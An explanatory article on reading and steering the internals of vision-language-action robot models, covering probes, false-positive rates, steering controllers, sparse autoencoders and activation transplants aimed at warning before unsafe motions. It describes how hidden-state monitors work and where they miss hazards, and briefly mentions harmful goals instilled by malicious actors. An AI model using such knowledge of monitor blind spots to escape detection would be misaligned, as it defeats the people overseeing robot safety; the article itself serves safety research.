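# Reading unsafe physical intent from the internals of vision-language-action models

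## What a robot model computes before it moves, and how it can be read

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot motion. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it further on recordings of robots, many of them under human remote control. Most of this training is imitation. The network learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation, as Li, Yin and colleagues explain in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

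A VLA uses one network for perception, planning and control, which robot engineers used to divide among separate modules. Engineers could check whether a planning module's map contained an obstacle. A VLA has no such map, only layers of numbers between the camera and the motors. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers represent, and since 2025 some have studied VLAs. The safety question is whether researchers can tell from the numbers, before the robot moves, that the motion will crush or hit something or hurt someone. The warning has to come early because, as Li and colleagues point out, no content filter can correct a physical mistake afterwards.

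Companies are preparing such robots for homes and factories. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* that the Norwegian-American company 1X planned to bring its humanoid NEO into American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Human operators would help control it at first. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In *Trends in Robotics* (2026), Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to run Atlas humanoids on Gemini Robotics models, starting with car manufacturing.

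### From an instruction to a motion

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, receives one camera image and an instruction such as "put the glass on the shelf". According to *OpenVLA* (2024), two image encoders each divide the image into patches and compute a vector, a list of numbers, for every patch. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format that Llama 2, the language model at the core of OpenVLA, uses for words. Llama 2 then receives the 256 converted patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence, in which each position is a token.

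Llama 2 processes the row in layers. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, and is then transformed further. The vector that a layer computes for one token is called a hidden state. In the earliest layers, the hidden state at the word "glass" holds little more than the word itself, but in later layers it can also carry information about the patches that show the glass.

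The model outputs each motion step as seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for its opening. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins. For instance, if vertical steps in the training data mostly lay between −2.56 and +2.56 centimetres, each bin would be 0.2 millimetres wide. They then replaced the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary with these bins, so the network generates motions the same way it would generate text, one token at a time. It produces about six steps a second on a single consumer graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later variant that outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens.

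How hard the gripper presses on the glass depends on the robot's lower-level controller and on what the robot runs into as it makes the commanded movement, because none of the seven numbers is a force.

The π0 family, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces motion differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined a vision-language model of three billion parameters with an action expert, a separate set of about 300 million parameters that handles the robot's joint readings and its actions. The vision-language part, or backbone, processes two or three camera images and the words. The action expert begins with pure noise: 50 random vectors, one for each of the next 50 actions. In ten passes it refines them into a usable motion. Each pass computes a direction $v$ in which to shift all 50 actions and takes a small step along it:

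$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions, $o$ is the observation (images, words and joint angles), and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished motion). The result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model outputs together. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 50 covers one second.

This design is still in use. *π\*0.6* (2025) enlarges the action expert to 860 million parameters. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes flow-based VLAs as generating motion by refining noise, and proposes starting from recently executed actions instead.

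Researchers can record hidden states at any layer and any token of the backbone. In π0, the backbone has 18 layers, each with 2,048 numbers per token. Researchers can also record hidden states in the action expert, at each of the 50 action tokens in each of the ten passes. OpenVLA has no action expert, and the nearest equivalent is the positions where it outputs action tokens.

What a monitor can detect depends on which part of the model it reads. In π0 the action tokens draw on the images and words, but the image and word tokens cannot draw on the joint readings or the actions. The backbone's hidden states are therefore complete before the action expert starts refining the actions, and they are the same whatever noise it starts from. Suppose one random draw leads the gripper round the side of the glass and another leads it straight into the glass. A monitor on the backbone returns the same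 score for both, because only the action expert's states and the chunk itself differ between the two. In the π\*0.6 model the developers also stop the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone, but the backbone still learns to predict a tokenised version of the same actions, so there is reason to expect its hidden states to contain information about motion.

### The time between computing and moving

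Black, Brown and colleagues timed each part of π0 on a consumer graphics card with three camera images. On robots that run at 50 actions a second, they executed 25 of the 50 actions in a chunk and then computed a new one. If execution starts as soon as the chunk is ready, the cycle looks like this:

| Point in the cycle | Time since the computation began | What a monitor could read |
|---|---|---|
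| Image encoders finish | 14 ms | Image vectors |
| Backbone finishes | 46 ms | Backbone hidden states at every layer |
| Ten refinement passes finish | 73 ms | Action expert's hidden states and the finished chunk |
| Last of the 25 actions begins | about 550 ms | Nothing new until the next chunk |

A monitor on the backbone can warn only 27 milliseconds earlier than a monitor on the finished chunk. The time the robot takes to carry out the chunk can provide a larger margin. If the gripper would not reach the glass until the twentieth action, a warning at 73 milliseconds comes almost 0.4 seconds before contact. If it would reach the glass in the first action, the warning leaves no extra time, and a moving arm also needs time to stop.

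During that half second the robot carries out its actions without using new images. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes how often commands reach the robot's controller from how often new observations influence the plan, and notes that a long chunk raises only the command rate. If a child's hand lands on the shelf 100 milliseconds after the camera frame, no hidden state contains information about it, so no probe can detect it until the model computes the next chunk.

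Some systems compute the next chunk while the robot still executes the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause between chunks. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) do this by fixing the first actions of the new chunk to those that the robot will carry out anyway during the computation. With a delay of 300 milliseconds and one action every 20 milliseconds, that is 15 actions, and a warning from the new computation comes too late for all of them. Delays of this size are ordinary. Black, Galliker and Levine cite 321 milliseconds for a version of OpenVLA that its developers had tuned for speed. Delays also vary from moment to moment. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), which covers a relative of the VLA that also predicts how the scene will change, counts the whole path from camera to command as delay. Network jitter and uneven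 scheduling on the graphics card make that delay hard to estimate precisely.

### Linear probes and their scores

The usual instrument for reading hidden states is a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from them while the VLA itself stays frozen. A linear probe is the simplest sort:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top x + b$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $x$ by its own weight in $w$, adds the products and adds a constant $b$. The result $\hat{y}$ is an estimate of a quantity such as the gripper's height. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gripper will touch the glass, $\hat{y}$ is a score, and a higher score means contact is more likely.

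In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) follow the standard method. They run recorded inputs through the frozen model, store each layer's hidden states, pair them with the measured quantity, and choose the probe weights that minimise the prediction error. They then test the probe on a held-out tenth of the data. Before fitting, they average the hidden states of all tokens in a layer into one vector, and they state that they assume this average keeps most of the relevant information. That assumption may not hold for small objects, because a glass that covers 5 of 256 image patches contributes only about 2 percent of the average over the image.

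R-squared, one of three scores that recur in this literature, measures how well a probe predicts a continuous quantity such as grip force. Suppose the true peak forces in three trials are 2, 4 and 6 newtons, and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Guessing the mean, 4, every time would give 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so R-squared is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. In this example the probe underestimates the strongest grip, which is the one most likely to break a glass, but R-squared doesn't measure which trials the errors fall on or whether the predictions are too low.

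AUROC, a measure for yes-or-no questions, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the probe scores two dangerous chunks 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe chunks 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one dangerous and one safe chunk, and the dangerous chunk scores higher in five of them. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

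AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide when to stop the robot. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the example flags one of the three safe chunks, a false-positive rate of 33 percent, and misses the dangerous chunk that scored 0.4. A π0 robot that starts a new chunk every half second computes 7,200 chunks an hour. If nearly all of them are safe, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means about 72 needless stops an hour, more than most households would tolerate.

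### Why decoding a quantity does not show that the model uses it

Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear probes to the backbones of four models: OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a π0 variant that outputs action tokens. Using the best layer for each quantity, they recovered the gripper's position with an R-squared of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with 0.53 to 0.99. Scores for the upcoming action were well below those for position, and were roughly a third lower on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots, than on LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks. The researchers suggest that policies trained on scripted simulator data tie actions rigidly to positions, and that real-world action labels are noisier.

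The high scores for position are not very surprising, because the gripper is visible in the camera image. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so its hidden states can only have got the position from that image. The probe shows that the model's layers preserve this information. The weaker result is more relevant to predicting harm, since the danger usually lies in where the arm is about to go.

A more basic problem is that a probe finds a statistical relation between hidden states and a label, which may have no influence on the robot's behaviour. The backbone may encode that an object is made of glass because this helped it describe pictures before it was used in a robot, while the action expert makes no use of that information. The probe may also be detecting something else that correlates with the label. If most of the glasses in the training pictures are in kitchens and most of the plastic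 cups are in offices, a probe for "fragile" can score well by detecting kitchens.

To find out whether the model uses a quantity, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch the action. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the probe's own weights, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha w$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. If the gripper rises higher as $\alpha$ increases, $w$ has some causal influence on height. Buurmeijer and colleagues obtained graded changes in motion this way. They treat readability and control as independent properties, because being able to read a quantity doesn't show that the model uses it. Even a graded effect is limited evidence, since a strong push can move the network into states that never occur in normal operation, and its behavior there is weak evidence of how it ordinarily produces a motion.

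A failed probe also proves little. The information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or averaging over tokens may have removed it. It may also not exist yet. Buurmeijer and colleagues remark that how a robot will eventually grasp an object may not be distinguishable early in the attempt.

### What "unsafe physical intent" can mean

"Unsafe physical intent" is shorthand for information inside a model that its upcoming action will cause harm. The phrase can cover four different situations, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

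Suppose a child's hand rests on the shelf while the robot carries the glass towards it. Anyone with the camera image can check whether a hazard is in view. The model registers the hazard if its hidden states differ consistently between shelves with hands on them and shelves without, and probes can give evidence of this. Whether the planned motion is dangerous depends on the action chunk, the robot and the objects together, so someone has to execute the chunk or simulate it well to find out. For the model to also have a harmful goal, it would have to select the motion because it leads to injury, and select another that does if someone moved the hand away.

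A visible hazard, a model's registering of that hazard, a dangerous planned motion and a harmful goal can each occur without the others. A robot whose model registers a hand may steer around it or hit it anyway. It may also crack a glass that is thinner than it looks, when nothing in the camera image shows the danger. The same motion towards a shelf can be dangerous when a glass is there and harmless when the shelf is empty. Cases like this are behind the argument, reported in the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), that robots need an understanding of context well beyond what chatbot alignment has aimed for. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 concern visible hazards, whether models register them, and whether planned motions are dangerous. They do not test for harmful goals, and a network that imitates demonstrations can crush a glass without having anything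 that deserves to be called a goal.

*The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026) similarly separates accidental physical harm from harmful goals, whether a malicious actor instils them or poor alignment produces them. The institute, a new non-profit that wants to build a research community around robot models, counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build such models, against dedicated safety funding that, to its knowledge, "rounds to zero". This contrast calls for some caution because the institute is raising money for this work. However, the call for papers for its first workshop, at the robotics conference CoRL 2026, invited four-page papers on VLA interpretability and welcomed negative results, which does suggest that the field is at an early stage (Häon, 2026).

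One of the workshop challenges that the Physical AI Safety Institute proposes is about interpretability. Entrants would receive a trained world action model and a set of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), and would have to find the internal features that correspond to safety-relevant properties of the surroundings, such as fragile objects or nearby people. The organisers would score the answers against annotations that the entrants had not seen. The challenge fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the institute's case, which focuses on models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. The institute leaves broken objects and collisions from everyday unreliability to the manufacturers, arguing that nobody will buy a robot that fails so often. Features for glass and for people could help with either problem. But the annotations describe the surroundings, so a winning entry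 would show that the model represents the glass, not whether the gripper is about to break it. Testing for that would require labels based on what the robot did next.

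## Speed, height and gripper motion: the first probes and interventions

Speed, height and gripper opening were natural quantities to start with because the robot's log records them, so nobody has to annotate them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) went straight to intervention. They looked for neurons in a VLA whose meaning they could put into words, such as "slow" or "up", and activated them while the model generated actions.

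### Naming neurons by the words they promote

Besides attention, each layer of a VLA's language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The block's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$, called value vectors, stay fixed once training ends. The activation of neuron $i$, written $m_i(x)$, depends on the input. Each neuron therefore pushes the hidden state along a fixed line, and the input determines only how far.

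A value vector is the same length as a hidden state, so one can pass it through the model's output stage as if it were the final hidden state and see which tokens score highest. One vector in layer 14 of PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, gives "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Another, in layer 15 of π0, gives "tough" and "strength". The method comes from research on text models. It needs no robot data, so Häon and colleagues preferred it to techniques that first train a second network on recorded hidden states.

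They sampled ten vectors per layer and looked for a common pattern in at least 4 of each vector's top 30 tokens. About as many vectors had such a pattern after robot training as before it, even though robot training rewards only correct actions. Action tokens appeared in every layer and were most common in the last. But 4 tokens out of 30 is a lenient criterion, and the robot may never use the word meanings that survived training.

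To test whether the neurons affect motion, the researchers picked a cluster of neurons with similar top tokens and set each activation $m_i(x)$ in it to a constant $\alpha$. They chose some clusters by hand and found others automatically, by grouping those of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 value vectors that had similar top tokens and taking the group closest to a word such as "up".

### Fast and slow in simulation

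The simulated tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tasks. The researchers tried clusters of 10 and 20 neurons at strengths ($\alpha$) from 2 to 20, with ten rollouts per task. The gripper's displacement was on average 27.73 percent larger with the "fast" neurons on than with the "slow" neurons on, and 148.54 percent larger in the most extreme configuration. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. The effect size (the difference in means divided by the spread of the data) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one configuration displacement was negligibly smaller with the "fast" neurons on. Because the tests compared two interventions with each other, they also don't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" neurons slowed it down.

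Displacement also depended on which layers the neurons came from. "Up" neurons from the first half of the network produced a mean displacement of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for those from the second half and 0.098 for those from all layers. This fits the expectation that later layers deal more directly with motion.

Displacement is an incomplete measure of success, because an arm that moves further may also drop what it is carrying. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured task completion while applying the same kind of fixed override to OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites. The unmodified model completed 71.37 percent of its tasks. At strength 20, it completed 27.37 percent when the aim was a higher arm and fewer than 2 percent when the aim was a faster one. At strength 5, most tasks still succeeded, but average speed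 and height changed by less than 5 percent. When the aim was a higher arm, the average height at strength 20 was lower than with no steering in all four suites.

Babu and colleagues attribute the problem to the constant steering strength. Their alternative measures how far the arm is from a target height or speed at every step and adjusts the strength accordingly, using either a standard feedback rule or a small controller trained separately for each task. In LIBERO, success then stayed at 71 percent or higher, partly because the controllers steered so little that average speed stayed within about 4 percent of the unsteered robot's. The trained controller did better on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, where it raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres a second and success rose from 40 to 48.9 percent.

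They also argue that a VLA cannot compute speed within a single pass, because each pass starts from only the current observation. That seems too strong for OpenVLA, which outputs a displacement per step. At a fixed step rate, that displacement determines the commanded speed. The argument works better for smoothness and acceleration, which depend on several steps.

### Low and slow on a real arm

Häon and colleagues ran the physical test on a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, although their abstract names the model as π0. The model could not do the tasks without further training, so they recorded 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, and 120 of moving a toy seal to a plate slowly, at medium speed or fast. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so if neurons for "low" then lowered the arm, the model had probably connected a word from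 its language training with a kind of motion.

Over ten rollouts per condition, with six neurons at strength 10, this happened for half of the words. "Low" produced the lowest trajectories and "slow" the smallest movements, while "high" and "fast" produced motion much like that without intervention. The researchers suggest that the model's ordinary motion may already count as high and fast. Intervening on six random neurons made little difference, which is some evidence that the words matter.

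The speed result is weaker than it looks. At each step, the researchers computed every variant's action but executed only the unsteered one. This kept the comparison clean, because every variant received the same images, but it didn't test whether a steered robot would stay slow once its slower motion changed the camera's view.

The "slow" cluster was also a mixture. Three of its six neurons had "safe" or "safety" among their top tokens, and two of the six "fast" neurons had "risk". Nobody tested the "safe" neurons alone, so the results don't show whether an internal word for safety affects how the arm moves.

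In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another robot. They again used six neurons at strength 10, this time to steer π0.5 on a Mobile ALOHA arm towards red or yellow chips. The results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This does not refute the UR5 result, because the experiment tested colour rather than motion and the steered neurons in π0.5 can influence the action only through the action expert. It does cast doubt on the earlier finding that steering beats prompting. The UR5 prompts were phrases like "low place penguin in basket", which made for a poor test of prompting.

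Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector for "up" may behave differently in another model or task. Later work has had more success in steering the direction of motion. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fixed single learned features in OpenVLA at a high value. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in the intended direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent.

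### Reading positions and actions

Buurmeijer and colleagues started from logged motion instead of words and looked for the direction in the hidden state that tracks it. Their framework borrows two notions from control theory. A feature $\xi$, such as the gripper's height, is *feature-observable* at layer $\ell$ if some function of that layer's hidden state returns its value. It is *feature-controllable* at that layer if some change to the hidden state, after passing through the remaining layers, brings the feature into a desired range. Both definitions are all-or-nothing, but the experiments measure how closely a linear function meets them.

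The previous section gave the scores for these probes, called linear observers, which were highest for position and lowest for upcoming actions. The researchers fitted them for π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and for OpenVLA on BridgeData V2. The gripper results showed the same difference between states and actions. Probes identified almost perfectly whether the gripper was open or closed, but their accuracy for the upcoming open-or-close command varied more between models. Scores for states hardly changed between LIBERO and DROID, so the drop on real recordings affected only actions.

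The set-up makes states easier to probe than actions. A state already exists when the camera takes its picture, so the network only has to preserve it. The network still has to work out the action, and these probes read the backbone before the first action token or refinement pass. In π0 and π0.5, the action expert's random starting noise enters later, so even a perfect probe could recover only what the possible motions have in common.

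The labels also lose information. For models that output chunks of actions, the researchers averaged each action over the whole chunk. If the gripper descends 3 centimetres in the first half of a chunk and rises 3 centimetres in the second, its vertical-motion label is zero, the same as for a gripper that stays still, even though it might hit something on the way down. Averaging the hidden states over tokens can destroy more action information.

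The effect of architecture is less clear than it first seemed. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that action features were poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. In their September 2026 version, which covers more models, they found that the gap between simulated and real data was larger than any gap between architectures. They tested OpenVLA there only on real recordings, with a single camera image and no joint readings, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of π0.5 in a simulator.

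### The smallest shift that satisfies a limit

A fixed override pushes equally hard whether or not the robot needs correcting. The controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues first takes a reading and acts only if the reading is out of bounds. Let $\xi = w^\top x + b$ be the probe's reading of hidden state $x$, and $\xi_{\max}$ the highest value allowed. The controller adds a vector $u$ to the hidden state:

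$$u = \begin{cases} (\xi_{\max} - \xi)\,\dfrac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} & \text{if } \xi > \xi_{\max} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower limit works the same way in the other direction.

Suppose the probe reads a lift of 0.30 metres and the ceiling is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, let the hidden state have only two numbers, $x = (0.6, 0.3)$, with probe weights $w = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $b = 0$. The reading is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30. The squared length of $w$ is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so

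$$u = -0.05 \times \frac{(0.3,\ 0.4)}{0.25} = (-0.06,\ -0.08)$$

The new hidden state is (0.54, 0.22), and its reading is 0.162 + 0.088 = 0.25, exactly at the ceiling. This is the smallest shift that reaches the ceiling, because any movement at right angles to $w$ changes the hidden state without changing the reading. Had the reading been 0.20, the controller would not have changed the hidden state. A constant shift of the same size would have lowered that reading to 0.15 unnecessarily, and would have lowered a reading of 0.40 only to 0.35, still well above the ceiling.

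The formula guarantees only the probe's reading. If the arm is about to lift the glass by 0.35 metres but the probe reads 0.24, the controller does nothing. When it does act, the later layers may partly undo the shift or respond to it in some other way. Feature-controllability is defined for the feature after those layers, so researchers have to measure whether the robot stays within the limit. When the researchers pushed along $w$, they obtained graded changes in all six continuous action dimensions, across 50 LIBERO episodes with π0 and π0-FAST. The gripper command responded less regularly, and pushes in later layers had less effect, perhaps because the hidden states there are larger, which makes the same push relatively smaller.

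Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, trained linear classifiers on the action expert of π0.5 to separate successful from failing attempts, then shifted the hidden states along the classifier's weights. Shifting towards "success" might not improve the outcome, so they chose the sign and strength of the shift by trial. Average success on 15 altered LIBERO tasks rose from 44.4 to 66.2 percent. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, also intervene in the action expert to improve task success rather than to produce a chosen speed or height.

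### Whether the robot obeyed

Buurmeijer and colleagues used π0.5 for tests with a moving robot, both in LIBERO and on the DROID hardware platform. They fitted the observers on 50 rollouts of the unmodified model. Each feature was now a property of a whole attempt, such as how high the arm lifts an object or where it grips it.

The first simulated test required the arm to lift an object either less than 10 centimetres or more than 20 on the way to its destination. The controller greatly increased the share of rollouts that met the limit and kept task success high. Prompting had no meaningful effect. The value-vector method of Häon and colleagues kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74 percent of rollouts but never raised it above 20. Drawing up to 100 candidate chunks and choosing the one that best fitted the limit succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, presumably because the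 model almost never proposed a suitable motion.

Clipping, the simplest method, also did well. It leaves the model unchanged and corrects the commanded motion afterwards. It needed no tuning for the upper limit. For the lower limit, the researchers had to add a 4-centimetre margin. The gripper can rise only so far in one control step, so the correction has to begin early.

The other tests involved choices that are harder to express as limits on coordinates. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot did what the researchers preferred, out of 100 for the bottle task and 50 for each hardware task.

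| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Prompt | Value vectors | Minimal controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by the base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by the handle (hardware) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (hardware) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (hardware) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

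The mug task shows the clearest gain on a real robot. Every method picked up the mug, but gripping it by the rim puts a gripper finger in the coffee. The controller reduced rim grips from 86 to 26 percent of attempts. In the blender and oven tasks it chose correctly in all 50 rollouts, though at 95 percent confidence the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The researchers counted a rollout as a success once the robot had handled the chosen object, and did not test whether it then finished the task.

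Reading and correcting the hidden states added about 1 percent to the computing time, or less than a millisecond on a model that takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Choosing among 100 candidate chunks added 583 percent.

### What a motion limit is worth for safety

Capping speed or height can reduce harm, since a slower arm hits with less energy and a glass that falls 10 centimetres is less likely to break than one that falls 40. But engineers can impose such caps without reading hidden states, and clipping did this well for height. Clipping also acts on the command itself, whereas the hidden-state controller relies on an estimate that may be wrong. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and could complement filters on the robot's output.

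Motion limits also take no account of what is around the arm. When Babu and colleagues tested the task of putting a mug in a microwave, fixed steering towards a greater height made the arm strike the top of the microwave. A low height limit can also cause harm if a child's hand is resting on the table, because keeping the glass within 10 centimetres of the surface shortens its fall but brings it closer to the hand. A gripper that moves slowly can still crush what it holds. The outcome depends on both the scene and the coming actions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) formalises this by treating the later physical state as a function of the starting state and the whole sequence of actions.

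The grasp and object tests come closer to what safety needs, because rules like "by the handle" or "not the fork" can't be written as a cap on the gripper's displacement. In these tests, the hidden states contain usable information about what the robot is going to do. But the researchers decided that choosing the fork was unsafe before they fitted the observer. All of the observer's training rollouts came from the same task, so it had no examples from which to learn that a fork is dangerous in a blender but harmless on a dinner table.

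## Sparse features, and whether the policy acts on what it represents

The observer in the blender test could track the choice between fork and banana only because researchers had defined that choice beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns, without labels, to express each hidden state as a sum of a few recurring components, called features. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. In principle, this could reveal a feature for "gripper about to hit something" that nobody had thought to look for.

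### How a sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state apart

Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a single meaning. A network keeps track of more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number takes part in encoding many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder gives every quantity room for a direction of its own, in a dictionary with more directions than the layer has numbers. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used up to eight times as many, which makes 8,192 directions for the 1,024 numbers in π0.5's action expert. Their autoencoder has two steps:

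$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W^\top z + b$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b$ from the hidden state $h$ and scores how strongly the result points along each direction, given by a row of $W$. It keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder adds up those 64 directions, each weighted by its score, to rebuild the hidden state as $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$ over about 500,000 recorded hidden states.

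Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h = (1.2, 1.7)$, with $b = 0$ and four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The scores are 1.2, 1.7, 2.08 and 0.06. If the encoder can keep only one score, it keeps the largest, 2.08, and the decoder returns 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.248, 1.664). This differs from $h$ by 0.06, about 3 percent of the length of $h$. If the third direction is active mostly when the gripper nears a glass, researchers may name it after that event.

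To test a feature, researchers change its score while the robot runs. Jin and colleagues multiply the score by a factor $\alpha$ and add only the resulting difference to the original hidden state, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, and setting $\alpha = 1.5$ makes it 50% stronger.

A robot can fail even when its policy's hidden states are reconstructed accurately. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's hidden states at layer 16 with reconstructions that captured 99.9 percent of the variance, success fell from 68 percent to zero. OpenVLA divides actions into discrete bins, so a small error can move an action token into another bin and then affect the tokens that follow. π0.5, which outputs continuous motion, kept a success rate above 95 percent at every layer the team tested.

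### Moving activations from one task to another

Grant and colleagues compared five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters: π0.5, SmolVLA, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (the OpenVLA variant with continuous outputs). They used ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, as a control. The latest version of the study covers more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated.

In their main causal test, the researchers copied activations from one episode into another. They recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, such as putting a bowl on a stove, then overwrote those layers with the recording at every step of a second task, such as opening a drawer. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, the direction of the robot's actions was closer to that of the first task than the second. The robot completed the second task in only 2.6 percent. Random vectors of the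 same length disrupted the robot without redirecting it, and its actions were closer to the first task in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, which is near chance.

For other models, the result depends on the measure. X-VLA scored 99.8 percent when the researchers left out near-ties, but 52.8 percent when they counted them. GR00T scored 57.0 percent on the direction of its actions and 6.7 percent on the velocity of its gripper.

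The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a UR10e arm, using one task that puts a plush toy in a bowl and another that stacks blocks. With activations transplanted from the block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was about the toy. In the reverse test, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 attempts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. With random vectors instead, it did the uninstructed task once in 48 attempts. The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 attempts the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air.

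Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. The transplant is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because one of the two overwritten layers is the action expert's last, so the recording determines the output of every refinement pass. In simulation, a transplant with the same starting noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. The physical test also reused the starting noise, so the arm was in effect replaying a recording made when the object was elsewhere. Without the transplant, the arm reached for the object's new position. Better evidence comes from a benchmark that moves objects without altering the network, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent.

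The transplant shows that the hidden states at the end of the action expert almost completely determine the motion. A probe there may be accurate because it reads a nearly finished plan. Such a probe is useful for warnings but reveals little about how the model formed the plan.

### Instructions that a model encodes but may not use

A linear probe on the late layers of each of the five VLAs identified the type of prompt the model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99 percent accuracy. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, which covered three models, Grant and colleagues reported that robots did about as well with an empty prompt as with the correct one, and called language "read but not used". Their newer results no longer support so broad a claim. The table gives success rates with the correct prompt and with an empty one. In LIBERO's object suite, the scene largely shows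 which task to do, while the goal suite has ten goals in the same scene.

| Model | Object suite, correct → empty | Goal suite, correct → empty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – |

OpenVLA-OFT on the object suite is the clearest case of a model encoding the instruction but barely using it. On the goal suite, all four models in the table depend heavily on the instruction.

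Even where π0.5 needs an instruction, it doesn't follow the instruction's full meaning. When the prompt told it *not* to do the task, it completed the task in 96.7 percent of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7 percent under the normal prompt. This isn't very surprising, since robot training data probably contains few negated instructions. But a household might well rely on instructions such as "do not touch the glass".

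In the study's most convincing causal test, the researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone, computed from the difference between the true instruction and the filler. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction of the same size and 2 with the direction for another task. Unlike in the transplant, the rest of the network still had to compute the motion from the current images.

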